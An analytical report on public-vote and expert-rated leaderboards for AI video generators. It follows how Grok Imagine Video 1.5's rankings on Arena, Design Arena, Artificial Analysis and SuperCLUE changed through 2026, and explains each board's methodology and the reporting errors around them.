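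Rankings can also be less reliable when some models have far more votes than others. A study reported by Michigan Engineering (2025), the news site of the University of Michigan's engineering school, compared several ranking methods for AI models. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and otherwise it could make a newer model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system from competitive gaming, gave the most consistent results with uneven counts. Elo's results depended heavily on its settings. Jason Mars, who co-wrote the study, said that an accurate ranking requires a large number of comparisons.

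The preview was one of these newcomers, with about 5,500 votes on a board where established models had tens of thousands. Arena, then called LMArena, had already added a correction to its ranking software that reweights votes to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly. Even with this correction, a new model's rating is still based on fewer votes.

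## Open public voting: Arena and Design Arena

Arena and Design Arena both let the public judge the videos. On Arena, voters also choose the images and write the prompts, so a model's rating depends on what they ask for as well as what they like.

### An Arena contest, step by step

In a help article updated on 26 March, Arena (2026) describes how a video contest works:

1. The user logs in. Visitors without an account cannot generate videos.
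2. The user uploads one image, adds a prompt and submits them.
3. Arena picks two models at random, and each makes a video. This can take up to ten minutes, and the user gets a notification when the videos are ready.
4. The user watches both videos and votes for one. Arena requires the user to view both before voting.

Arena then shows the names of the two models. Only votes cast before that point count toward the ranking, according to Arena's FAQ.

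Users cannot choose which models to compare. In March, each user could start only two generations every 24 hours, although Arena said the limit might change. If each generation counts as one contest, the 5,500 votes reported for the preview of version 1.5 would have taken 100 people about four weeks at that limit. The limit makes it hard for a few enthusiasts to sway a rating unless they open many accounts.

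The clips usually last 5 to 8 seconds. Version 1.5 and Seedance 2.0 can both make 15-second clips, but the votes are little evidence of how well either model keeps a longer scene coherent. Arena also accepts only one image per prompt, so it doesn't test Seedance's ability to combine several images, videos and sound clips.

Only some models produce sound, and Arena pairs models at random, so voters may compare a clip that has dialogue and effects with a silent one. On Arena's December board, Google's Veo 3 placed 23rd with sound and 33rd without it, and Veo 3 Fast placed 24th and 34th. The two versions of each model may have faced different opponents, but a ten-place difference in both cases suggests that voters favor clips with sound. Version 1.5 and its main rivals all generate sound, so they gain this advantage mostly against older models.

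The pairing is also less even than "at random" suggests. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the Arena policy in force when the preview joined the board, usually gives public models an equal chance of selection but lets Arena select new or leading models more often. This adjustment can be large. Between the boards of 10 February and 6 March, xAI's earlier 720p model gained about 53,000 votes, so it took part in roughly 43% of the board's new contests. Of the 33 models on the February board, 26 gained fewer than 900 votes each. Arena says it reweights the votes so that the ratings stay unbiased however often each model appears.

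### Whose votes count

Video Arena started on the chat platform Discord, where members of Arena's server could vote on videos made from other people's prompts. When Arena opened the contest on its website in January 2026, it said Discord had limited who could take part. It expected the website to bring in more languages and kinds of prompt, and warned that scores and rankings might change.

Three changes to the voting data followed, which Arena recorded in its changelog:

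- **13 January:** Arena began to apply its filters more consistently, including one for votes in which a model's identity had leaked. It also started removing duplicate votes on the video boards.
- **21 January:** Votes from the website joined the votes from Discord.
- **10 March:** The video boards moved to a single category of votes, all from the people who wrote the prompts. Arena dropped its separate "Author Vote" ranking because it no longer had any other kind of vote.

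Two copies of Arena's image-to-video board show how ratings moved in January. The 9 January copy used only Discord votes, and the 21 January copy included votes from the website. Both list the makers but not the models' names, so the table matches entries by maker, position and vote count.

| Maker | 9 January | 21 January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1401±14 | 1402±13 | +1 |
| Google | 1391±14 | 1386±13 | −5 |
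| Alibaba | 1346±11 | 1335±12 | −11 |
| Google | 1339±9 | 1328±12 | −11 |
| Google | 1331±8 | 1322±10 | −9 |
| ByteDance | 1323±21 | 1312±14 | −11 |
| Kuaishou (Kling) | 1298±14 | 1284±14 | −14 |

The order of these seven models stayed the same, but the gap between the top Google model and the Kling model grew from 103 points to 118. The new filters and the new voters both arrived between the two dates, so it is impossible to tell from the boards which had the larger effect. But the gap between two existing models can change by about 15 points in two weeks without a new version of either.

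Since the March change, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the resulting pair of videos. Bystanders on Discord could judge which clip looked better, but the prompt writer also knows what the clip was supposed to show. Each pair now gets one vote, whereas several people could vote on the same pair on Discord, so the votes are closer to being independent, as Arena's confidence intervals assume.

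The board had 246,130 votes on 9 January and 2,699,223 on 1 December, so votes from the Discord-only period make up at most about 9% of the December total.

### Testing before release and the preliminary label

Arena could announce a rating for the 1.5 preview three days before xAI opened it to developers because Arena lets companies test unreleased models. Voters see these models under codenames, if they see any name at all. Under the April policy, a test has four stages:

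1. Arena adds the model under an anonymous label.
2. Voters judge it until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the company withdraws it.
3. Arena gives the result to the company privately.
4. Arena removes the model from the site.

A company may test several variants of a model and release only one. Arena then publishes only the released variant's score. Arena also gives the company data from the test to help it improve the model. According to its FAQ, Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

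When a company releases a model it has tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. The policy does not set a minimum number of votes. Arena introduced the label on 18 September 2025, after promising changes in response to criticism of its pre-release testing.

A model normally needs to be public before Arena can list it. The company can publish the model's weights, offer it through an API or make it available in a public service such as an app. There is also an early-release route, which has stricter conditions:

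- The company publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks of the score.
- It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- It makes the model available in Arena's direct chat, where users choose a model by name.

If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the model again.

It is unclear which route the 1.5 preview took. xAI opened the API on 3 June, well within two weeks of Arena's announcement on 31 May, though the general release on 16 June would have been two days late. But according to Arena's March help article, users cannot generate videos in direct chat, so a video model probably could not have met the direct-chat condition unless Arena had since added the feature. The preview may have qualified through xAI's consumer site instead.

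On either route, the score came mostly from votes cast before the release, so it should have carried the preliminary label. It is unclear whether it did. Most of the June articles treated first place as settled.

Arena has since tightened its listing rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires an API or public service to be available worldwide, and an API must also have clear pricing and documentation. Companies can still test several variants before release.

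### Arena's image-to-video standings in 2026

The table shows the leader on each date and the closest rival. The December board does not give confidence intervals or the number of votes for each model.

| Date | Leader | Rating | Leader's votes | Closest rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | xAI's earlier model (720p) | 1402±9 | 13,668 | A Google model, 1401±12 | 1 |
| 6 March | xAI's earlier model (720p) | 1404±6 | 66,616 | Veo 3.1 with sound (1080p), 1402±12 | 2 |
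| 8 April | Seedance 2.0 | 1449±11, preliminary | 6,998 | xAI's earlier model (720p), 1,420 | 29 |
| 31 May | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview | 1,473 (reported) | Over 5,500 (reported) | Seedance 2.0, 1,467 (reported) | 6 |
| 1 December | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,510 | – | Kling 4.0, 1,498 | 12 |

xAI's earlier model was already first on Arena's board of 10 February, six days after its 720p version joined. It was still first on Arena's board of 6 March. That board names only the makers, but Aigazine, a technology news site, identified the Google model in second place as the 1080p version of Veo 3.1 with sound. The 480p version of xAI's model was fifth, 23 points behind the 720p version.

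The two leaders were effectively tied on both dates. Between February and March, xAI's model gained about 53,000 votes and its interval shrank from ±9 to ±6. The Google model in second place gained only about 800 votes, and its interval stayed at ±12. More votes for xAI's model alone could not have shown which was stronger.

By 8 April, Seedance 2.0 was 29 points ahead of xAI's earlier model, according to the top Arena rankings reproduced in *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's paper on the model. Seedance's rank range was first to first, so no other model could have been ahead of it within the published intervals. xAI's model had 220,941 votes, more than thirty times as many as Seedance.

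ByteDance drew two further conclusions from this result that the votes do not support. The paper treats the rank range as a sign of "consistently top-ranked performance across evaluation dimensions", but the range reflects only the uncertainty in a single overall rating. ByteDance also pointed out that Seedance's 720p video had beaten 1080p models, and suggested that motion and coherence mattered more to viewers than resolution. That may be true, but Arena's voters do not give reasons for their choices, so they could have preferred Seedance for something else, such as its sound.

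*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives another result from the spring, with Seedance at 1,454 and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 at 1,444. The 1.5 preview passed both at the end of May, according to the ratings that Build Fast with AI and aibestat reported.

Version 1.5 lost first place between June and December, but the date is unknown because Arena's changelog records when most of the new rivals joined the board, not their ratings at the time. Four of the models that were above it in December joined between 3 August and 2 September, and HiDream-O1-Video 1.0 followed on 30 September. Kling 4.0 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash have no entry in the log, which runs to 26 October, so they probably joined after that.

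A blog post by invideo, a company that sells video software, compares ratings from two boards with different scales. It describes a fall from first place at about 1,473 in June to fourth at about 1,328 in August, but the first rating comes from Arena and the second from Artificial Analysis' board without sound. Version 1.5 had no drop close to 145 points on Arena, where its rating was still 1,453 in December.

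### Why version 1.5 fell to eleventh

New models account for most of the fall, since seven of the ten models above version 1.5 in December came out after June. Eight models had ratings above 1,473, so version 1.5 would have been ninth even if it had kept that reported June rating. Its 20-point drop lowered it by only two more places.

Seedance 2.0 went from 6 points behind version 1.5 to 26 points ahead. Both models were already on the leaderboard in June, so the arrival of new models does not explain this 32-point swing. The ratings of other older models help show which of the two models' scores changed.

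| Model | Spring | End of May | 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,449 (8 April) | 1,467 | 1,479 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | – | 1,473 (preview) | 1,453 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 1,444 (undated) | – | 1,443 |
| xAI's earlier model (720p) | 1,420 (8 April) | 1,421 | 1,410 |

Between the end of May and December, version 1.5's lead over xAI's earlier model shrank from 52 points to 43, while Seedance 2.0's lead over the same model grew from 46 to 69. By this measure, Seedance's rise accounts for 23 points of the 32-point swing between the two, or more than two thirds.

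The ratings from the end of May are second-hand, but the longer comparison does not depend on them. Seedance's lead over xAI's earlier model grew from 29 points in April to 69 in December, and its lead over HappyHorse 1.0 grew from 10 points in the spring to 36.

Scores also shifted toward Seedance 2.0 on Arena's text-to-video board. On 12 May, it scored 1457±9, 22 points ahead of HappyHorse and 89 ahead of OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro (Arena, 2026). By 1 December, those leads had grown to 52 and 112 points.

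Several things could have caused it.

Ratings can shift as more votes come in, because early ratings are more likely to be wrong by chance. But Seedance later gained 40 points relative to xAI's earlier model, far more than its April interval of ±11. Chance could more easily explain the 9 points that version 1.5 lost relative to the same model. If xAI tested several variants and released the one with the highest score, that score was probably a little too high. With five equally good variants and intervals of ±9 to ±12, the highest score would be about 5 to 7 points too high on average. The number of variants xAI tested is unknown.

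**Different voters.** Arena's changelog lists no change to the video voting rules after March, so the rules probably stayed the same while version 1.5 was on the board, but the mix of voters may have changed. Arena added an average of about 8,000 image-to-video votes a day between March and December, and the people who joined later may have had different tastes or uploaded different kinds of images. The January boards show that a change in the votes can move the gaps between models by about 15 points. Arena has not published a breakdown of its video voters that would show whether this happened again.

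**Different opponents.** A model's expected rating can depend on which opponents it meets, because the rating model does not describe the votes perfectly. If version 1.5 did as well against older models as a rating of 1,473 predicts, but only as well against newer ones as a rating of 1,433 predicts, its rating would drift down to about 1,453 as the newer models came to make up half its contests. Seedance could have risen over the same months if it did relatively well against the newer models. Silent opponents probably became rarer as new models with sound arrived, but that does not explain the difference between Seedance and version 1.5. Both produce sound, so both should have lost the same advantage.

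The model itself may have changed. The announcement at the end of May was for the preview, while the December board lists "Grok Imagine Video 1.5" at 720p. The changelog does not record when the final model replaced the preview, or whether Arena kept the preview's votes. A slightly worse final model could explain the 9 points that version 1.5 lost relative to its predecessor, but not why Seedance gained relative to both the predecessor and HappyHorse, or why it gained on the text-to-video board. ByteDance may also have updated Seedance 2.0 without changing its name, which would fit the gains on both boards, but there is no record of such an update.

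The published ratings are not enough to choose between these explanations, and more than one may be right. Calculating a separate rating for each month's votes would help show whether Seedance rose gradually or jumped on a particular date. Arena has published its ranking software and releases some of its votes, so outsiders could try this if the released votes included video contests.

### The "1.5-agent" entry on the text-to-video board

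Version 1.5 did better on the text-to-video board, which it joined on 5 September as grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent. On 1 December, Arena (2026) listed "Grok Imagine Video 1.5" fifth with a rating of 1,487. Both names almost certainly refer to the same entry, since the changelog records no other text-to-video version of 1.5.

| Place | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,541 |
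| 2 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1,514 |
| 3 | Gemini Omni Flash | 1,511 |
| 4 | Kling 4.0 | 1,505 |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,487 |
| 6 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,487 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,480 |
| 8 | Wan 3.0 | 1,476 |

On the text-to-video board, version 1.5 was level with Seedance 2.5 and 7 points ahead of Seedance 2.0, although a lead that small may be due to chance. On the same day's image-to-video board, it was 42 points behind Seedance 2.5 and 26 behind Seedance 2.0. MiniMax H3 showed the opposite pattern, ranking third on image-to-video but eleventh on text-to-video.

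Version 1.5 also improved on xAI's earlier model by much more on the text-to-video board than on the image-to-video board. In text-to-video, it led the 720p version of the earlier model, rated 1,340, by 147 points, which implies that it would win 70% of votes between them. In image-to-video, the lead was 43 points, which implies 56%.

The word "agent" in the original name may explain part of this. The preview that xAI opened to developers in June needed a starting image. An agent could supply one by expanding the user's prompt, making a suitable image and passing it to the video model. xAI could then improve the result through a better prompt or first frame, neither of which it controls in an image-to-video contest. This is only an inference from the name, but it is a good reason not to treat fifth place as a second measurement of the image-to-video model.

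### Design Arena

Design Arena is newer and smaller than Arena. *Design Arena*, a profile by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed the company, lists a founding year of 2025 and a team of three. The company's founders, Grace Li and Kamryn Ohly, wanted to measure taste and usability, which they felt standard AI tests missed. The site covers websites, images, sound and video, and its votes come from what the company calls "live, organic users".

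As on Arena, Design Arena's voters compare models' work without seeing the models' names. Design Arena originally used an Elo system to turn the votes into ratings. It found what it called an "oversight" in that system and switched to the Bradley–Terry model on 7 October 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2025).

According to the changelog, the new calculation starts every model at a strength of 1.0. It then adjusts the strengths repeatedly until they change by less than 0.0001, or for at most 200 rounds, and converts the results to the 400-point scale that Arena also uses.

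With two models, the standard method for this kind of calculation needs only one round. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. The method divides each model's wins by 50, the number it would have if the two were equal. A's strength becomes 60/50, or 1.2, and B's becomes 40/50, or 0.8. A is now 1.5 times as strong as B, which matches its 60–40 record, so another round changes nothing. With dozens of models, changing one strength affects the best value for all the others, so the software needs many rounds.

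Design Arena also removes models more freely than Arena does. In 2025 it dropped several language models as "bottom performers", temporarily removed others because they cost too much to run, and suspended one whose answers took more than ten minutes. Arena also retires models from new contests, but it keeps many old ones on the leaderboard. Pika 2.2, for example, was still on the December image-to-video board, in last place. A model's rank on Design Arena therefore depends partly on which rivals the company has kept.

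Aigazine reported a rating of 1,354 for xAI's earlier video model when it led Design Arena's image-to-video ranking. Blockchain.News reported the 8 June announcement, which gave the 1.5 preview's rating as 1,357.

Ratings on Design Arena evidently drift as new votes and models arrive, so a rating from early in the year cannot be compared with one from June. The earlier model's image-to-video rating had fallen to 1,328 by 6 April, when the model was still in first place. The three-point gap between the two image-to-video ratings therefore does not show that version 1.5 was only slightly better than its predecessor.

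The preview's 49-point lead over Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.0 Fast is more informative, because the models were on the same board at the same time. It implies the preview would win about 57% of votes against either one. The report of the announcement gave no confidence interval or number of votes. If the lead rested on direct contests alone, about 200 votes, a small number for a public voting site, would put it at the edge of sampling error. The lead may well have been real, but nobody can confirm this from the published figures.

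The Design Arena lead was also much larger than the preview's reported 6-point lead over Seedance on Arena a week earlier. Design Arena's voters may have had different preferences or uploaded images that suited xAI's model better. The settings may also have differed, since Arena tested both models at 720p and Design Arena's resolution is unknown.

Version 1.5 ranked first on Design Arena on 8 June, its latest known result there. Many of the models that later passed it on Arena did not exist yet, so the June result is weak evidence of where it would rank on Design Arena in December.

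## Screened evaluators: Artificial Analysis

On 8 June, the @grok account announced that the 1.5 preview was 49 points ahead of Seedance 2.0 on Design Arena. That day's issue of RCTV's newsletter *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) reported that Seedance was 84 points ahead of the preview on Artificial Analysis' board with audio, 1,194 to 1,110. Both sites use blind paired votes, but Artificial Analysis writes the prompts and supplies the starting images itself, and counts only votes from evaluators it has screened.

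### How a version 2.1 contest works

By early December the company had moved its image-to-video boards to version 2.1 of its method. Artificial Analysis describes a contest that runs as follows:

1. The software picks a prompt, which consists of a starting image and a text written for that image. The board with audio has 1,000 prompts and the silent board has 500.
2. Two models each make a video from the same image and text. The standard request is for 10 seconds of widescreen video at 1080p and 24 frames a second, or the closest settings a model supports.
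3. An evaluator sees the starting image, the text and both videos, but not the models' names. The videos share one full-size player, and the evaluator switches between them.
4. The evaluator picks one video after playing each for at least 8 seconds. On the board with audio, the company asks evaluators to wear headphones and judge the sound too.

Artificial Analysis sorts its prompts by use case and capability. The ten use cases include advertising, live-action film, architecture and social media, and the ten capabilities include physics, camera control, human anatomy and text rendering. On the board with audio, the software picks one of the 100 combinations, each with the same chance, and then picks a prompt within it. Two of the ten capabilities are sound synchronisation and dialogue with lip movement, so about a fifth of the contests mainly test sound. On the silent board, the software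 draws at random from all 500 prompts.

Artificial Analysis uses hard prompts, with large movements and several subjects that interact, because simple requests no longer separate the best models. A person reviews each prompt before use. The company retires prompts that stop separating the models or no longer match what people ask for.

Artificial Analysis applies several playback rules to keep the comparison even. It never raises a video's resolution, so a 720p clip stays at 720p, but it shrinks anything above 1080p. On the board with audio, it also raises or lowers each clip's volume to bring it close to −18 LUFS (a unit of perceived loudness). A clip at −24 LUFS, for example, gets 6 decibels louder. The adjustment is the same throughout a clip, so the balance between speech and music does not change.

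Visitors to the company's website can still vote in its Video Arena, but their votes no longer count toward any video ranking. The votes that count come from what the company calls a "large pool" of evaluators, but it does not say how many there are or how it screens them. It gives more detail for the text-to-video boards, where about one contest in five is a check with a widely agreed answer. If an evaluator fails the checks, the company throws out every vote from that session. The image-to-video rules mention the screening but not these checks.

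### What version 1 did differently

In October, Artificial Analysis was still using version 1.1 on the image-to-video board with audio and version 1.0 on the silent board. It announced that month that version 2.1 would bring new prompts, 1080p video on the silent board and a wider choice of models. The version 1 silent ratings therefore probably came from videos below 1080p.

The two boards also had different voters. The ratings with audio used only screened evaluators, but the silent ratings also included public votes from before 1 January 2026. Grok Imagine Video 1.0 came out later in January, so those votes almost certainly included no videos from it or version 1.5. They could still affect both models' ratings indirectly. If public votes had raised an older model's rating, for example, a newer model would have gained more by beating it.

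### The standings from June to October

| Date (2026) | Board | Place of version 1.5 | Rating | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | With audio | Second | 1,110 | Seedance 2.0, 1,194 |
| 22 June | With audio | Second | 1,113 | Seedance 2.0, 1,194 |
| August | With audio | Fourth | 1,111±8 | Seedance 2.0, 1,191±7 |
| August | Silent | Fourth | 1,328 | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,365 |
| October | With audio | Ninth | 1,067±17 | MiniMax H3 (768p), 1,140±16 |

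The June ratings warrant some caution because they come from RCTV, which labels its issues as AI-generated, but they agree closely with the company's August figures. Version 1.5's June place on the silent board and its rating under version 2.1 are unknown. Its latest known result is from October.

Version 1.5's rating did not drop over the summer, but it fell from second to fourth place because Gemini Omni Flash and MiniMax H3 moved above it.

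By October the leaderboard had split into tiers. Only 19 points separated the top seven models, and each could have ranked anywhere from first or second to sixth or seventh. FLUX 3 was eighth, 35 points below that group. Version 1.5 was another 19 points back, and HappyHorse 1.1 was 6 points behind it.

Artificial Analysis gave version 1.5 a rank range of ninth to tenth, which it calculated by simulating the whole leaderboard. Arena's rule, which compares the models' separate intervals, would have given a range of eighth to twelfth for the same ratings.

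### Why 1,111 and 1,067 are on different scales

Version 1.5's rating was 44 points lower in October than in August, but Artificial Analysis had changed the anchor in between. In August it fixed Seedance 1.5 Pro at 1,000, and in October it fixed the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 at 1,000 instead. Kling's August rating was 1,072, so the change of anchor alone would have lowered version 1.5 by 72 points, to 1,039. Its October rating was 28 points above that.

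The gaps between version 1.5 and the same rivals show better what happened.

| Rival | Version 1.5's lead in August | Version 1.5's lead in October |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | −73 | −73 |
| Seedance 2.0 | −80 | −54 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | +5 | +6 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | +27 | +25 |
| Veo 3.1 | +27 | +39 |
| Kling 3.0 (1080p) | +39 | +67 |

Version 1.5 held steady against these models or gained on them. Seedance's expected share of votes against it fell from 61% in August to 58% in October, although chance could explain that. The gap between their ratings narrowed by 26 points, with a margin of error of 27. That margin combines the errors on the two gaps, about 11 points in August and up to 25 in October.

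Version 1.5 fell from fourth in August to ninth in October because five new models entered the board above it: FLUX 3, FLUX 3 Max, Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and MiniMax H3 Max. Of the three models above it in August, Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3 were still above it in October, and a newer Gemini Omni Flash had replaced the third.

The company also seems to have discarded many of its August votes. Version 1.5's count fell from 5,840 in August to 3,463 in October, and Seedance 2.0's fell from 15,007 to 2,799. Version 1.5's interval doubled from ±8, but the smaller count alone would have widened it only to about ±10. Most of the remaining increase probably comes from the company's new statistical method, which adds the uncertainty in the other models' ratings.

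### Whether version 1.5 opened in first place

Several articles in June mistakenly attributed two of Arena's figures to Artificial Analysis. They reported that the preview had entered Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking in first place, with a rating of 1404±6, which is actually version 1.0's rating, and a gain of 52 points over version 1.0. One was Basenor's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5: 7 Things Developers Need to Know* (2026), a blog post from a shop that sells Tesla accessories. KOCPC published the same figures.

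The figures don't fit Artificial Analysis' boards either. On the board with audio, a score of 1,404 would have been 210 points above the leader on 8 June. The score was possible on the silent board, where HappyHorse 1.0 had 1,402 in April, but the ±6 margin of error is too small for a new model. On the August board with audio, every model with a ±6 margin had more than 14,000 votes, while version 1.5 still had fewer than 6,000.

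The claimed gain is also wrong for both boards. In August, version 1.5 led version 1.0 by 35 points on the board with audio and by 3 points on the board without audio.

On 22 June, RCTV tried to reconcile the numbers by writing that version 1.5 had "settled" at 1,113 from a "debut score" of 1,404 on 8 June. But its own 8 June issue gave the rating as 1,110 and said the board did not support a first-place debut. RCTV also attributed the claim to xAI's launch materials, although neither of xAI's June announcements mentions a ranking.

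Version 1.5 may still have held first place briefly, since xAI opened the preview to developers on 3 June and the earliest known rating is from five days later. New models' ratings can change a lot on this board. In early April, HappyHorse 1.0 was 2 points ahead of Seedance 2.0 with audio, according to WaveSpeed (2026), which warned that the ratings were only two days old. By 8 June, HappyHorse was 100 points behind. Version 1.5 may have had a similar early peak, or led the silent board at some point in June, but there is no reliable evidence for either. Its predecessor did open in first place in January, as *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported at the time.

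### Where the 1,330 rating came from

The other doubtful number from June is a rating of "about 1,330" on an unidentified "Image-to-Video Arena". Zhang reported it with a first place, and WinBuzzer reported it with a place "near the top". Three known ratings are within a few points of it.

| Model | Board | Date | Rating | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | Silent board | Early April | 1,331 to 1,333 | Third |
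| Version 1.0 | Design Arena | 6 April | 1,328 | First |
| Version 1.5 | Silent board | August | 1,328 | Fourth |

The silent board fits WinBuzzer's description well. Version 1.5's rating with audio moved by only 3 points between early June and August. If its silent rating was as steady, it would have been close to 1,330 in June. That would have put the model in fourth place or a little higher, which counts as near the top.

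Zhang's first place is harder to match with version 1.5 on that board. Seedance 2.0 had a silent rating of 1,355 in April and 1,337 in August, so for version 1.5 to rank first, Seedance would have had to fall below 1,330 in between. Gemini Omni Flash, which led in August with 1,365, had also been out since May.

Zhang may have been describing version 1.0. The article says that version 1.5 "builds on its predecessor's success" and gives the ranking in the same sentence, so it is unclear which model the ranking belongs to. Version 1.0 ranked first on Artificial Analysis in January. In April it ranked first on Design Arena, with a rating of 1,328. If Zhang meant version 1.0, WinBuzzer could have taken the number from Zhang's article or from the same source.

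So the silent board is the likeliest origin of WinBuzzer's figure, but nobody has established it.

### How much the sound matters

Artificial Analysis never pairs a silent video with one that has sound, so comparing its two boards gives a rough idea of how much of a model's lead comes from its sound. These are the gaps from August.

| Pair | With audio | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 over version 1.5 | 80 | 9 |
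| MiniMax H3 over version 1.5 | 73 | 18 |
| Gemini Omni Flash over version 1.5 | 71 | 37 |
| Version 1.5 over version 1.0 | 35 | 3 |

Without sound, Seedance 2.0 would win 51% of votes against version 1.5, down from 61% with sound. Seedance's advantage in August therefore came mostly from its sound, or from how well the picture matched it. Gemini Omni Flash kept about half of its lead on the leaderboard without sound, so its picture was probably better than version 1.5's too.

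xAI advertised better sound and motion in version 1.5, but on the silent board it scored almost the same as xAI's earlier model. Almost all of the improvement that evaluators noticed was on the board with audio.

Version 1.0 had shown the same weakness in text-to-video. RCTV's *Grok Imagine vs. Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that in early June the model ranked fifth on the silent board but fifteenth with audio, 145 points behind Seedance. Evaluators evidently liked its sound less than its rivals'. RCTV wrongly attributed the gap to Grok Imagine having no sound generation of its own, although xAI had announced in January that the model made sound and picture together.

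These comparisons do not perfectly isolate the effect of sound, because the boards had different prompts and the silent one included the old public votes. Less consistent voting on the silent board could also shrink the gaps, but it should shrink them all by roughly the same proportion, and Seedance lost almost nine tenths of its lead while Gemini Omni Flash lost about half.

Sound might also help explain why version 1.5 did so much better on Arena, where it was reported to be 6 points ahead of Seedance in June. That result is much closer to the silent result here than to the one with audio. Arena's voters seem to prefer videos with sound, but Arena doesn't ask them to wear headphones or level the volume. They may notice whether a video has sound without judging closely how good it is. Nobody has tested this, and the two sites differ in many other ways.

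### Whether 720p is a handicap

The Decoder reported that version 1.5 had a maximum resolution of 720p when xAI released it. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels, and Artificial Analysis's rule against enlarging videos preserves that difference. Evaluators have the 1080p starting image beside the videos, so they can see any detail a model has lost.

Still, the measured effect of resolution is small. Some models appear on a board at two resolutions, which makes a fairly direct test possible.

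| Model | Board | Resolutions | Lead of the higher one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | Artificial Analysis, with audio, August | 1080p and 720p | 6 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Artificial Analysis, with audio, August | 1080p and 720p | 12 |
| Veo 3.1 with sound | Arena, early 2026 | 1080p and standard | 7 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.0 | Arena, March | 720p and 480p | 23 |

The Veo ratings come from Aigazine. A 12-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. The first and third leads in the table are within the margin of error. Kling Pro and Kling Standard are separate products, so they may differ in more than resolution. The step from 480p to 720p seems to matter more than the one from 720p to 1080p.

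Resolution cannot explain version 1.5's 80-point deficit to Seedance 2.0 in August, because both models were at 720p. In October the two highest-rated models made 768p and 720p video. An extra 12 points would not have raised version 1.5's rank on either board with audio.

By October, version 1.5 itself was probably competing at 1080p. xAI had added that resolution since June, and the company's price for the model had changed to the 1080p rate. Between August and October, version 1.5 gained an average of about 10 points on the eleven named rivals that were on the board in both months. Based on the Kling results, a higher resolution would produce about that gain, but some of the rivals may have changed settings too, and a gain of this size could be due to chance.

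### Set prompts and the public's own

Artificial Analysis removes much of the luck by drawing every model's tests from the same list of prompts, with the same length and format. On Arena, one model may get an easy portrait while another gets a crowded street, and only a large number of votes evens this out. Fans of a company cannot organise to raise its rating on Artificial Analysis, since their votes don't count. Artificial Analysis also says it accepts no payment for listing a model or for a favourable result.

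Artificial Analysis decides what counts as a typical video. It samples categories evenly, so architecture and property count as much as everyday consumer clips, regardless of how often people make each kind. The list of capabilities draws partly on the company's work with leading AI developers and on those developers' goals. Evaluators also get short hints before each vote about what to look for. The hints probably make the votes more consistent, but they also make them less like an ordinary viewer's reaction.

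Retiring prompts that no longer separate the models can widen the rating gaps between them. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B on half of the prompts, and 50% on the other half. It wins 55% overall, which puts it 35 points ahead. If the company retires the second half, A's lead doubles to 70 points, although neither model has changed. The ratings are therefore best read as results on difficult requests. Someone who wants a simple pan across a photograph may see much less difference between the models.

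The category rankings could help people with a particular use in mind, but they need many votes. A model with 3,500 votes on the leaderboard with audio would have about 350 for each capability. By the usual approximation, its margin of error in one category would be about ±37 points, more than the gap between first and seventh place in October.

Artificial Analysis and Arena use different methods but agree about many of the models above version 1.5. MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.5, Seedance 2.0, Wan 3.0 and Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash were all ahead of it on Artificial Analysis in October and on Arena in December. An exception is SkyReels V4, which was 27 points behind version 1.5 with Artificial Analysis' evaluators in August but 24 points ahead of it with Arena's public in December.

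## Tests marked against set criteria

In October 2026, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 scored 65.79 on a Chinese test called SuperCLUE and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63, although Seedance 2.5 ranked above version 1.5 on both Arena and Artificial Analysis. SuperCLUE marks each model against set criteria instead of asking people which of two videos they prefer. It gives a zero for any video a model fails to make.

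### How marking differs from voting

In a marked test, a person or an AI model scores each video on its own. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, ask an AI judge for three marks from 1 to 5. One is for whether the right thing happens (reasoning), one for whether the scene stays stable over time (consistency) and one for looks. The total is

0.4 × reasoning + 0.3 × consistency + 0.3 × looks

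Suppose a good-looking clip shows a dropped apple floating upward and scores 2, 5 and 5. A plainer clip shows the apple falling correctly and scores 5, 4 and 3. The plainer clip wins, with a weighted total of 4.1 against 3.8. With equal weights, both clips would average 4.0.

Neither total would change if a third model joined the test, whereas a new rival can shift the gap between two models' vote-based ratings.

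Marks can also show that every model is weak, whereas a voting board has a leader however poor the videos are. WorldReasonBench tested eleven video models, none from xAI, and also scored them on questions about what happens in each video. Seedance 2.0 came first with 39.8 out of 100. The order still depends on the criteria, as Google's Veo 3.1 Fast was second on those questions but fourth on the three-part mark.

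### SuperCLUE's October ranking

SuperCLUE updated its image-to-video ranking on 23 October. The scores below come from 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site.

| Model | Total | Basic ability | Applied ability | Official place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 71.46 | 67.10 | 75.82 | First |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 67.38 | – | – | Reference only |
| Wan 3.0 | 66.63 | 68.51 | 64.75 | Second |
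| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 65.79 | – | – | Reference only |
| Seedance 2.5 | 64.63 | – | – | Joint third |
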